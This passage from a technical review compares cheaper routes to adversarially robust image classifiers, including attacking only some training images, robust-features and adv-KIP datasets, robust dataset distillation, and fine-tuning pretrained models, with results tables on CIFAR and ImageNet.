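A related method, CAPER, drops the images whose internal features change most when random noise is added. It saves very little, at most 4% of the training compute according to Ravi Ganesh, Sekeh and Corso, in *Can Deep Networks Be Highly Performant, Efficient And Robust Simultaneously?*

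### Attacking only some of the images

Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, kept every image but fixed in advance which ones the program would ever attack. They first trained an ordinary network and ranked the images by how uncertain its predictions were. They then attacked the hardest images with seven steps of PGD and trained on the others as they were. On CIFAR-10 this gave:

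| Images attacked | Passes per image | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 15,000 | 3.1 | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 25,000 | 4.5 | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 50,000 (all) | 8 | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Attacking half the images kept 96% of the robust accuracy. The result was similar on CIFAR-100 and on 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Choosing the images at random worked about as well as choosing the hardest, so ranking them by difficulty is unnecessary. Choosing the easiest was much worse.

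These robust accuracies are higher than others for CIFAR-10 because the attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is only 2.3/255 per value. Losch and colleagues also tested the usual limit of 8/255 and saw the same quick rise in robustness as they attacked more images, except that robust accuracy on both CIFAR datasets fell to zero when they attacked only the hardest 10%. This did not happen when they selected images at random.

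Dolatabadi and colleagues tried something similar at 8/255, attacking a coreset of half the images and adding the other half unattacked. The network reached 84.31% clean and 40.05% robust accuracy, close to the 83.14% and 41.39% of full adversarial training. Training on the attacked coreset alone gave 80.67% clean and 45.23% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues had also found that mixing clean images into every batch raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

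### Why robustness spreads to other classes

Losch and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 while attacking only one class. Attacking only cats gave 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes, where an ordinary network has almost none. Attacking only cars gave 17.1%. Similarity between classes mattered surprisingly little. Robust accuracy on trucks was 53% after training with attacks on cats and 35% after training with attacks on cars. Classes that are hard to classify helped the others most.

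A likely reason is that all classes share every layer of the network except the last. These layers compute features, such as edges, textures and shapes, that the network uses for every class. An attack on a cat picture is designed to make these features resemble those of another class, such as trucks. To resist it, the network has to rely on features that small changes can't easily alter, and those also help it recognise trucks. Cats resemble several other classes, so attacks on them probably test more of the shared features than attacks on cars do.

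But the robust accuracy that other classes gained from attacks on cats fell from 37.8% to 12.0% when the attack budget was doubled. A network trained with attacks on only one class may also learn to treat signs of an attack as evidence for that class. This would explain why cars reached 94% robust accuracy when only cars were attacked, compared with 85% when all classes were. Spreading the attacks over images from all classes removes that shortcut and gave much more robustness for the same number of attacked images.

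Experiments on new tasks support the idea that the robustness lies in shared features. Losch and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 or the ImageNet subset, froze all its layers except the last, and trained a small new classifier on top for a different dataset. Attacking 30% of the original images gave nearly as much robustness on the new task as full adversarial training. This worked only when the training loss weighted attacked images much more heavily than the others, and that weighting sharply reduced both clean and robust accuracy on the original classes that were never attacked.

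Single-step attacks gave nearly the same results in these experiments. Attacking 30% of the images with one step takes 1.3 passes per image, compared with 2 for attacking them all. This saves about a third of the passes, and attacking even fewer images can't save much more, because ordinary training already takes one pass per image.

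## Datasets built to make ordinary training robust

Groups that train on fewer images, or attack fewer of them, still have to run their own attacks. A more ambitious plan is to run the attacks once, build a training set from the results and publish it. Anyone could then train a robust network on that set in the ordinary way, with one pass per image. Because the set contains only labelled images, it should in principle work with any network design.

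### The robust-features dataset

The best-known dataset of this kind began as a test of a theory. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, wanted to explain why ordinary networks are so fragile. They call any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number a feature. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

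$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

The outline of a pair of ears may be both useful for classifying an image and robust to small changes in it. A faint texture can be useful without being robust, because a small change can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, so the network also learns fragile ones, which an attacker can exploit. If this is right, training on a dataset without fragile features should produce a robust network, even without attacks during training.

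Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. Its second-to-last layer turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, and its answer depends only on these numbers. They built their CIFAR-10 version as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially.
2. For each training image $x$, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
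3. Change the starting image in 1,000 gradient steps so that its numbers come as close as possible to those of $x$:

$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

4. Store the result $x_r$ with the label of $x$.

Suppose $x$ is a frog and the starting image is a truck. The new image is labelled "frog" and has the features that the robust network uses to recognise the frog. The features that the robust network ignores should still come from the truck. The starting images are random, so those features are unrelated to the labels and a new network can't learn from them. This assumes that the gradient steps don't change the ignored features, which Ilyas and colleagues had no way to enforce.

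They limited the attacker by the Euclidean length of the whole change, as Losch and colleagues later did. These are their results on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust-features dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, same recipe with an ordinary network as filter | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
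| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The third row is a control. The recipe made classifiers robust only when the filter was a robust network, so rebuilding the images alone doesn't help.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on the right data yields good robust accuracy. But the perturbations they tested were small. A length of 0.5, spread evenly over an image, changes each colour value by only about 2.3/255. At that length, the new network had less than a third of the robust accuracy of the network used as the filter. Some of what it learned applied only to the artificial images. At length 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77% on the images it had trained on, 62% on new artificial images made by the same recipe and 48% on real test images.

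The tests used two gradient attacks, one of which was PGD with up to 2,500 steps. They included no gradient-free attacks, and AutoAttack did not exist yet.

### A dataset optimised against attacks

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, took a more direct approach with adv-KIP, a method that adjusts the pixels of the training images until a model trained on them resists attacks. The difficulty is working out how changing one training image would affect the finished model, which seems to require training a new model after every change.

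Kernel regression avoids this because its predictions come from a formula. For training images $X$ with labels $Y$, the prediction for a new picture $x$ is

$$f(x) = K(x, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}\,Y,$$

where each entry of $K$ measures how similar two pictures are. Tsilivis and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel, which takes the gradients of a network's output with respect to its weights, one for each picture, and multiplies them together as a dot product. For a network with infinitely wide layers and a very low learning rate, this kernel stays constant during training, and the formula gives the predictions of the fully trained network. The computer can therefore differentiate the final loss with respect to every training pixel.

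Adv-KIP then works much like adversarial training, except that it updates pictures instead of weights:

1. Start with a set $X_S$ of ordinary training images and their labels $Y_S$. The main CIFAR-10 set has 40,000 images.
2. Draw a batch of real images and attack them with PGD, using the kernel's current predictions.
3. Change $X_S$ and $Y_S$ slightly to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. Repeat until robust accuracy on held-out images stops improving.

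On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the kernel model reached 60.14% clean accuracy and 36.30% accuracy under PGD. The original KIP method, which has no attack step, produced datasets that gave models almost no robustness even to FGSM.

Tsilivis and colleagues next trained real networks on the finished set. They also built a new robust-features dataset, using a filter network trained against attacks with a limit on each colour value, the usual kind of limit. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack, both at 8/255:

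| Network | Ordinary training, adv-KIP data | Ordinary training, robust-features data | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small three-layer network | 72.10% / 67.03% / 0.00% | 59.15% / 52.91% / 0.00% | 58.07% / 31.49% / 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 68.87% / 49.06% / 0.89% | 51.62% / 25.64% / 0.02% | 44.35% / 24.41% / 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 74.88% / 53.18% / 0.27% | 61.59% / 34.64% / 0.40% | 69.69% / 24.88% / 24.09% |
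| ResNet20 | 81.53% / 0.20% / 0.00% | 66.29% / 7.35% / 0.00% | 73.95% / 39.17% / 35.35% |

AutoAttack fooled the small network trained on adv-KIP data on every test image, even though the network had twice the robust accuracy of adversarial training under PGD and 14 points more clean accuracy. Similarly, on MNIST, networks trained on adv-KIP data scored about 97% under 40-step PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack, while an adversarially trained network scored 95.82% and 88.77%.

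ResNet20 failed even against PGD, and Tsilivis and colleagues could not explain why. They suspect that the network learns features unlike those of the simple kernel used to build the data. If so, even the apparent robustness depends on which network the user chooses, and one dataset may not work for everyone.

### Confident answers and missing gradients

The separate results of AutoAttack's four attacks point to the cause. The small network trained on adv-KIP data kept 66.33% accuracy against the improved PGD on cross-entropy, but almost none against the three attacks that don't follow the gradient of cross-entropy. Its accuracy was 0.00% against both the targeted attack on the scale-independent loss and FAB, and 0.03% against Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

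That gradient had almost disappeared. If $z_j$ is the network's score for label $j$ and $p_j$ the probability it gives that label, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{\,z_j - z_y}\Big), \qquad \nabla_x L = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y).$$

Suppose the correct label's logit exceeds that of its only serious rival by 20. The rival's probability is then about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds $1 + 2\times10^{-9}$ to 1, so the computed loss is exactly zero and PGD has little or no gradient to follow.

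Confidence of this kind offers no protection. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 would make it far more confident without changing a single answer, so every adversarial example would still work. Croce and Hein's loss removes the effect of scale by dividing one gap between scores by another. In its simplest form it is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The factor of 100 cancels out.

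Tsilivis and colleagues followed the small network through training on each kind of dataset. The loss and the gradient shrank towards zero on test images it classified correctly and grew on those it got wrong. Adversarial training instead lowered the loss on both groups and left the network less confident than its accuracy justified. With adv-KIP data, accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 rounds, when the training loss had already reached zero and further training could do little except make the network more confident.

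Building the dataset against a better attack did not make the small network robust. When Tsilivis and colleagues used the scale-independent loss for the attacks inside adv-KIP, the network still had 64.88% accuracy under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

Their way of choosing networks may have made the problem worse. They picked the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy under PGD, and stopped training when that accuracy stopped improving. Masked gradients raise accuracy under PGD, so this procedure favours networks that have them.

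### A second test of the robust-features data

Tsilivis and colleagues say that their results shatter Ilyas's claim. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point out that the re-test left out data augmentation, the random flips and crops that are standard in image training and that Ilyas and colleagues had used. They built their own robust-features dataset, with a filter network trained against changes of limited length, and trained on it for 50 rounds. These are their results under AutoAttack:

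| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Length 0.5 | 4/255 per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

With augmentation during training, AutoAttack left about 20% accuracy for perturbations of length 0.5, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported under PGD. At 4/255, PGD with 1,000 steps left 14.35%, only two points more than AutoAttack, so there was little gradient masking. Ilyas's numbers therefore seem to hold up at the small perturbation size they were reported for. The zeros in the re-test are probably due in large part to training for up to 2,000 rounds without augmentation.

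But the robustness that survives is too small to be useful. Robust accuracy of 12% at 4/255 is barely better than the 10% that a classifier gets on CIFAR-10, at any perturbation size, if it labels every picture "cat". Li, Wang and colleagues did not test at 8/255. When their filter was a network trained against the usual limit on each colour value, accuracy at 4/255 was only 3.52%.

Li, Wang and colleagues also trained networks on robust-features data using methods that learn from pictures without labels, such as filling in hidden patches. These networks had almost no robustness once a simple classifier was added on top, and Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the data are not the only source of fragility. This is compatible with the claim by Ilyas and colleagues, which was only that fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples. Fragile features may well be a real cause, but training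 on the robust-features dataset gives much less robustness than adversarial training would.

### Robust distilled datasets

Most later attempts have tried to make the dataset tiny as well as robust. A distilled dataset contains a few synthetic images per class, often between one and 50, optimised so that a network trained on them behaves like one trained on the full data. On CIFAR-10, 50 images per class is 500 pictures in place of 50,000. Ordinary distillation aims only for clean accuracy. A robust version has to solve three problems inside one another:

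$$\min_{S} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta} L\big(\theta(S), x+\delta, y\big) \Big], \qquad \theta(S) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta, S).$$

The innermost problem trains a network on the synthetic set $S$, the middle one attacks that network on real images, and the outermost changes $S$ to make the attack less effective. Solving all three directly would take far too long, so each method replaces some of them with something simpler.

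One shortcut is to distil from a robust network. Many distillation methods already use a network trained on the real images as a guide, and that network is easy to train adversarially. Xue, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* with SRe2L, which trains a network on the real data, recovers synthetic images from it and then labels them. With ten images per class on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 42.42% to 12.81%, even though the adversarial training used a perturbation budget of only 1/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 9.96%, about the same as guessing.

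Their own method, GUARD, penalises curvature instead. For an attack of length at most $\rho$, a second-order approximation bounds the loss by

$$L(x+\delta) \lesssim L(x) + \rho\,\|\nabla L(x)\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 \lambda_1(x),$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The middle term is the most that the slope can contribute, and the last is the most that curvature can add. Xue and colleagues argue that the slope is small for a well-trained network, so they drop the middle term and work on the last. GUARD trains the guide network with a penalty on how much its gradient changes over a short step in the uphill direction, then distils as usual. The idea resembles GradAlign, which also penalises changes in the gradient.

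The theory behind GUARD is weak. It assumes the loss is convex in the pixels, which is not true of neural networks. For small attacks, the slope of the loss usually matters more than its curvature, which is why FGSM works. The formal bound also applies to the loss on attacked synthetic images, but a real attacker alters real images.

The measured gains are better than the theory. On ImageNette with ten images per class, GUARD raised clean accuracy from SRe2L's 42.42% to 57.93% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 4.99% to 19.69%. The perturbation budget was probably smaller than 8/255, because an ordinary network keeps almost no accuracy at that size and SRe2L still kept 5%. The Carlini-Wagner test clearly went wrong, because GUARD scored 58.67% under it, higher than on clean images. An attack can always leave an image unchanged, so it should not raise accuracy.

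Another method, trajectory matching, records how a network's weights change during training on the real data, then adjusts the synthetic images until training on them changes the weights in a similar way. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) uses the trajectory of an adversarially trained network instead, so that ordinary training on the synthetic images should imitate adversarial training.

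ROME, also from 2025, attacks the synthetic images during distillation and penalizes the distance between each class's average internal features before and after the attack. Matching averages is a loose requirement, because the features of individual images can change while their average stays the same. If two images of a class have feature values of 1 and 3, and an attack turns them into 3 and 1, the average stays at 2 and the penalty is zero.

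Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, make this objection and propose C2R, which looks at individual images. For each one it estimates the robust margin, the lead that the correct label still has after the worst attack:

$$m(x) = \min_{\delta}\Big[ z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k \ne y} z_k(x+\delta) \Big].$$

An image withstands every allowed attack only if its margin is positive. C2R estimates the margin with a low-compute version of PGD, which reuses the last perturbation and makes at most one backward pass. It then trains on the images with the smallest margins first. A second part of the loss pulls each image's features towards those of its attacked copy and of other images in its class, and pushes them away from those of other classes.

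### How much robustness the distilled sets give

Li, Ma and colleagues report that C2R beats earlier robust distillation methods by 2.8 points on average. Their main results use a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. An appendix has the scores under AutoAttack at several budgets. These are for CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class:

| Distilled set | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
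|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4M | 69.81% | 43.00% | 21.77% | 9.45% | 3.50% |
| ROME | 60.21% | 38.73% | 18.99% | 8.29% | 3.10% |
| C2R | 64.73% | 40.67% | 22.49% | 8.67% | 3.56% |

D4M is an ordinary distillation method that uses a diffusion model to generate typical images of each class. It is not designed for robustness, but it still scores higher than C2R at two of the four budgets, trails by less than a point at the other two, and has five points more clean accuracy. At 50 images per class, C2R's extra steps for robustness seem to have gained almost nothing under AutoAttack.

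At 4/255, networks trained on any of the three sets are less accurate than the classifier that always predicts "cat". Adversarial training does far better, even on a small network. The three-layer network that Tsilivis and colleagues trained adversarially kept 26.18% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, more than C2R's network keeps at 2/255.

The AutoAttack results stop at 4/255. For 8/255, Li, Ma and colleagues list five other attacks, the strongest of which leaves C2R with 0.10% accuracy. PGD, which takes many steps, leaves 2.58%, while the single-step FGSM leaves 0.91%. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, so either it was badly set up or the gradients were misleading. The appendix's description of AutoAttack fits Croce and Hein's test, but its citation is to a later attack with a similar name, so it is not quite certain which one was used.

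C2R helps more when there is only one image per class. At 4/255 it then scores 13.36%, compared with 1.93% for D4M, but its clean accuracy is only 35.04%. Datasets with more classes are harder. With 50 images per class at 2/255, C2R scores 6.49% on CIFAR-100 and 1.09% on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Why smaller sets can look more robust

Such results seem to conflict with those of *DD-RobustBench* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine ordinary distillation methods under several attacks. The paper concluded that networks trained on distilled data are more robust than networks trained on the original data, and that smaller distilled sets often do better than larger ones. If that were generally true, distillation would improve robustness without being designed to.

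Much of the effect comes from how they measured it. Besides robust accuracy, Wu and colleagues use the drop rate, the share of clean accuracy that an attack destroys:

$$\text{drop rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

A network that gets little right has little to lose, so poor clean accuracy can produce a good drop rate. The table applies the formula to their CIFAR-10 results under PGD at 2/255, and adds the classifier that always answers "cat":

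| Training data | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 84.45% | 14.92% | 82% |
| SRe2L, 50 per class | 63.28% | 16.12% | 75% |
| SRe2L, 1 per class | 13.49% | 7.17% | 47% |
| D4M, 50 per class | 69.81% | 23.08% | 67% |
| D4M, 1 per class | 23.39% | 8.86% | 62% |
| TESLA, 50 per class | 68.83% | 15.62% | 77% |
| TESLA, 1 per class | 47.07% | 19.10% | 59% |
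| None, always "cat" | 10.00% | 10.00% | 0% |

A classifier that ignores its input has the best drop rate in the table, followed by SRe2L with one image per class, which is right 13% of the time. For SRe2L and D4M, going from 50 images per class to one improves the drop rate but cuts robust accuracy by more than half. TESLA, a form of trajectory matching, is the only method whose smaller set also has higher robust accuracy, by 3.5 points.

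All three methods give higher robust accuracy with 50 images per class than training on all 50,000 images does, and D4M's is eight points higher. One possible reason, based on Ilyas's theory, is that a few hundred synthetic images contain few of the faint patterns that a network learns from a large dataset, so an attacker has fewer to exploit.

But a budget of 2/255 exaggerates this difference. In Li, Ma and colleagues' tests, D4M's accuracy under PGD falls from 23.08% at 2/255 to 3.84% at 4/255 and 0.06% at 8/255. Ordinary training leaves many images just beyond the reach of an attack at 2/255, so small differences in their distance from the decision boundary can change a score by many points. At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all of those images are within reach.

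### Who pays for the dataset

None of these datasets has given an ordinarily trained network useful robustness at 8/255 under AutoAttack. The highest score reported for any version of adv-KIP or the robust-features data is 3.58%, from VGG11 trained on an adv-KIP set made with a TRADES-style loss. To be useful on a small budget, a dataset that worked would also have to take little compute to make.

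Making a robust-features dataset requires a full run of adversarial training first. Generating the images then takes 1,000 gradient steps for each of 50,000 images, or 50 million passes through a ResNet-50, close to the 55 million passes in 100 epochs of ten-step adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues also made a version that starts from random noise and takes 10,000 steps per image. It raised robust accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5 from 21.85% to 29.40%.

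Ordinary training saves each user about 50 million passes if they would otherwise have run those hundred rounds. Making the dataset took about 105 million passes, so it would save compute overall from its third user onward, provided that users got the robustness they wanted.

Adv-KIP needs no robust network, but its kernel compares every training image with every other. For 40,000 images, the kernel matrix has 1.6 billion entries, which take up 6.4 GB at 32-bit precision and must be recomputed as the images change. Because this requires so much computation, Tsilivis and colleagues used only kernels of fairly shallow networks.

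Training on these datasets would not have saved much compute either. The networks trained on adv-KIP data for up to 2,000 rounds, or 80 million passes, which is as many as 200 rounds of seven-step adversarial training on all of CIFAR-10. Training on distilled sets does need very little compute, since a round has only a few hundred images, but the attacks then have to run during distillation, and someone has to repeat the distillation for every new image dataset.

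Anyone who makes a robust-features dataset already has the adversarially trained network used as the filter. That network is far more robust than the networks trained on the dataset, and publishing its weights would take no further computation.

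## Starting from models that already exist

Downloading a trained network avoids repeating the computation that trained it. But according to *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), nearly all widely used pretrained models in public collections have no robustness. A group can adversarially train such a model briefly, or find one of the few robust models and try to keep its robustness while adapting it to a new task. It can also leave the model unchanged and add random noise to its inputs, which gives a provable guarantee against small attacks.

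### Adding the attacks late

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) asked whether adversarial training needs attacks from the first round in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*. They trained a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD, then tested the finished network on images attacked using its earlier weights. Attacks from the early rounds hardly affected it. The weights had changed so much since then that most of the compute spent on those attacks was wasted.

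Their method, delayed adversarial training, starts with ordinary training. Once the training loss in a round is within a set percentage of its average over the last few rounds, the program switches to attacked images for the rest of the schedule. With ten-step attacks in only half the rounds, this saves as many passes as attacking half the images throughout. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (10-step PGD, 8/255) | Hours |
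|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, attacks throughout | 86.8% | 48.5% | 14.7 |
| WideResNet-28, delayed attacks | 87.9% | 49.7% | 7.8 |
| WideResNet-28, attacks throughout, early stopping | 87.1% | 49.2% | 10.9 |
| WideResNet-28, delayed attacks, early stopping | 87.9% | 53.6% | 4.1 |
| ResNet-18, attacks throughout, early stopping | 71.0% | 40.6% | 1.9 |
| ResNet-18, delayed attacks, early stopping | 69.9% | 41.1% | 0.9 |

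Judging by these timings, the wide network trained on clean images for about 85 rounds, and the run with early stopping then needed only about 30 rounds of attacks.

But the runs with attacks throughout were a weak baseline. Their ResNet-18 scores are about ten points below the 50.69% that Wong and colleagues got under a stronger test, after training a similar network with seven-step PGD for 69 minutes. The delay also saves less time on a shorter schedule. When Gupta and colleagues roughly halved the number of rounds, the delay cut training time by only 28%, from 9.5 hours to 6.8.

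Switching to adversarial training after the learning rate had dropped led to lower accuracy on both clean and adversarial images than switching earlier. Gupta and colleagues concluded that a fully trained ordinary network is a bad starting point, which would rule out nearly every model available for download.

In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) got good results starting from such networks. They fine-tuned for only ten rounds against PGD, with a learning rate that starts low, rises for a few rounds and then falls quickly. The low start is meant to preserve what the network learned from clean images, and the quick fall is meant to prevent robust overfitting. The two findings are compatible, because Gupta's late switches left the learning rate low for the rest of training, when the network needed larger updates to adapt to the attacks.

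On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WideResNet-28 fine-tuned in this way reached 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% under 20-step PGD, in 486 minutes. Jeddi and colleagues say this takes up to ten times less computation than full PGD training. Their figure apparently excludes the ordinary training that came first, since they report about 750 minutes for ordinary training of the same network on CIFAR-100. A group that had to do both would need around 1,240 minutes, a quarter of the time for full PGD training but longer than the free method takes.

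The data used to pretrain a model also matter. On ImageNet at 2/255, a standard ResNet-50 reached 69.5% clean and 43.0% robust accuracy after 32 hours of fine-tuning, compared with 68.0% and 45.0% after about 280 hours of full PGD training. With the same fine-tuning, a ResNet-50 pretrained on the order of a billion images reached 74.5% and 50.5%. The 32 hours don't include that pretraining, which no small group could have paid for.

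Both groups tested mainly with PGD, so their results have not been confirmed with AutoAttack. Severe gradient masking is unlikely, since both methods train on multi-step attacks and Gupta's networks also resisted 100-step PGD and attacks made on other networks. But if Jeddi's network lost three points under AutoAttack, as Mądry's public one did, it would score just under 49%.

### Keeping the features of a robust network

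If the starting network is robust, training on the new task may not require adversarial examples. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, first looked for the part of a network that makes it robust. They took Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, reset its last few blocks of layers and retrained only those on clean images. When they reset only the final layers, robust accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but it fell suddenly as they reset more blocks. Most of the robustness therefore lies in the earlier layers' features, as Losch and colleagues also found. Training on clean images destroys that robustness if those layers can change.

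The simplest form of robust transfer freezes every layer except the last, and trains a new last layer on clean images of the new task. These are the results under 20-step PGD:

| Robust source network | New task | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.59% | 11.63% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The other half | 8/255 | 58.48% | 15.86% |
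| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88% | 15.21% |

With an ordinary source network, robust accuracy was essentially zero in every case. But even the networks transferred from a robust source have less than half the robustness of networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 itself, which reached 45.84% at 8/255 and 53.11% at 5/255. The source network's own robustness also limits how much can be transferred. The ImageNet network, which Shafahi and colleagues had trained with the free method, kept only about 27% accuracy on ImageNet at 5/255, so the CIFAR-10 classifier inherited most of its robustness.

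Transfer does better than adversarial fine-tuning when labelled images are scarce. On subsets of CIFAR-100 with very few images per class, the frozen ImageNet network with a new last layer had higher clean and robust accuracy than the same network after adversarial fine-tuning, and it trained three times faster. With more images per class, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust.

Frozen features limit clean accuracy, because the network can't learn anything new about the pictures. Shafahi and colleagues therefore let all the layers change but penalised them for drifting from the robust ones. If $z(x)$ is the list of features that the network now computes for a picture and $z_0(x)$ the list from the original robust network, the loss is

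$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|z(x) - z_0(x)\|_2.$$

The program computes $z_0(x)$ once for each training image and stores it. Moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the strength of the penalty decided how much robustness survived:

| Penalty λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
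| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Frozen features | 72.05% | 17.70% |

With little or no penalty, fine-tuning on clean images erased almost all the robustness. With a penalty of λ = 0.005, the network kept all its robustness, and its clean accuracy was seven points higher than with frozen features.

Their tests also showed gradient masking. An ordinary ImageNet network with five extra layers on top appeared to have 6.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD, but an attack whose loss doesn't vanish when the network is very confident reduced this to 0.00%. The networks built on robust features withstood the same attack, though none of them was tested with AutoAttack.

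### Large pretrained models and few labelled images

Since 2025, researchers have tested adversarial fine-tuning on newer and larger pretrained models, using small datasets. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned six ordinary pretrained models for 50 rounds on five such datasets, including one of 100 aircraft variants and one of 196 car models. Fine-tuning on seven-step attacks at the full perturbation size often produced poor classifiers. A Swin transformer fine-tuned this way on the aircraft dataset, at 8/255, classified only 4.20% of clean images correctly.

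The damage happens early in training. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task rises from the first round. When fine-tuning included attacks at 4/255, Swin's accuracy on clean validation images stayed below 5% until about round 10 on a dataset of everyday objects, round 25 on the cars and after round 30 on the aircraft. The longer this delay, the worse the final accuracy. The attacks probably distort the pretrained features before the network has learned to use them for the new task.

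Ngnawé and colleagues avoid this by raising the training budget gradually. In round $t$ of 50, the attack may change each colour value by

$$\epsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < 12, \\ \epsilon\,(t-12)/25 & 12 \le t < 37, \\ \epsilon & t \ge 37. \end{cases}$$

The first twelve rounds are ordinary fine-tuning, so a program that skips the attack there saves about a fifth of the passes. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255:

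| Pretrained model | New task | Full budget throughout | Gradual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Everyday objects | 68.87% / 38.10% | 80.27% / 38.67% |
| Swin | Aircraft | 4.20% / 2.70% | 69.20% / 22.40% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained with captions | Cars | 1.30% / 1.10% | 90.00% / 55.20% |
| ViT | Dog breeds | 8.64% / 2.88% | 56.86% / 5.79% |

Gradually increasing the attack budget raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and dataset at 8/255, and robust accuracy in 28. It doesn't guarantee useful robustness, as the last row of the table shows. Jumping straight from no attack to the full budget usually failed, although Gupta's method does this successfully on CIFAR-10, which has far more images.

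A robust starting model, where one exists, can still be better. At 4/255 on the aircraft dataset, an ordinary ConvNeXt fine-tuned with the gradual perturbation budget reached 78.40% clean and 38.00% robust accuracy, while a robustly pretrained one fine-tuned at the full budget reached 78.30% and 62.00%. On the cars dataset, however, an ordinary ConvNeXt pretrained with captions beat the robust one on both measures. These robust accuracies come from a ten-step version of the improved PGD in AutoAttack, so they are probably somewhat too high.

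*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained models on six small datasets, after fine-tuning with ten-step attacks at 4/255. The tests cover clean images, common damage such as blur and noise, and AutoAttack with three ways of limiting the change, including the usual 4/255 per colour value. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, and on a set of satellite pictures, the best combination of model and training loss scored above 80% in all five tests. These are high scores for the field, though 4/255 is half the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

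The best starting model depends on how much fine-tuning a group can do. Averaged over all datasets and tests, the best result was about 66% after 50 rounds of full fine-tuning, 41% after five rounds and 43% when only the last layer changed. Robustly pretrained models took the top three places with five rounds and with last-layer training. With 50 rounds, an ordinary ConvNeXt pretrained on the larger, 22,000-class version of ImageNet came first, and the best robustly pretrained model came ninth. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reported a similar result for CIFAR-10, where adversarial fine-tuning provided most of the robustness and robust pretraining mainly made the fine-tuning faster.

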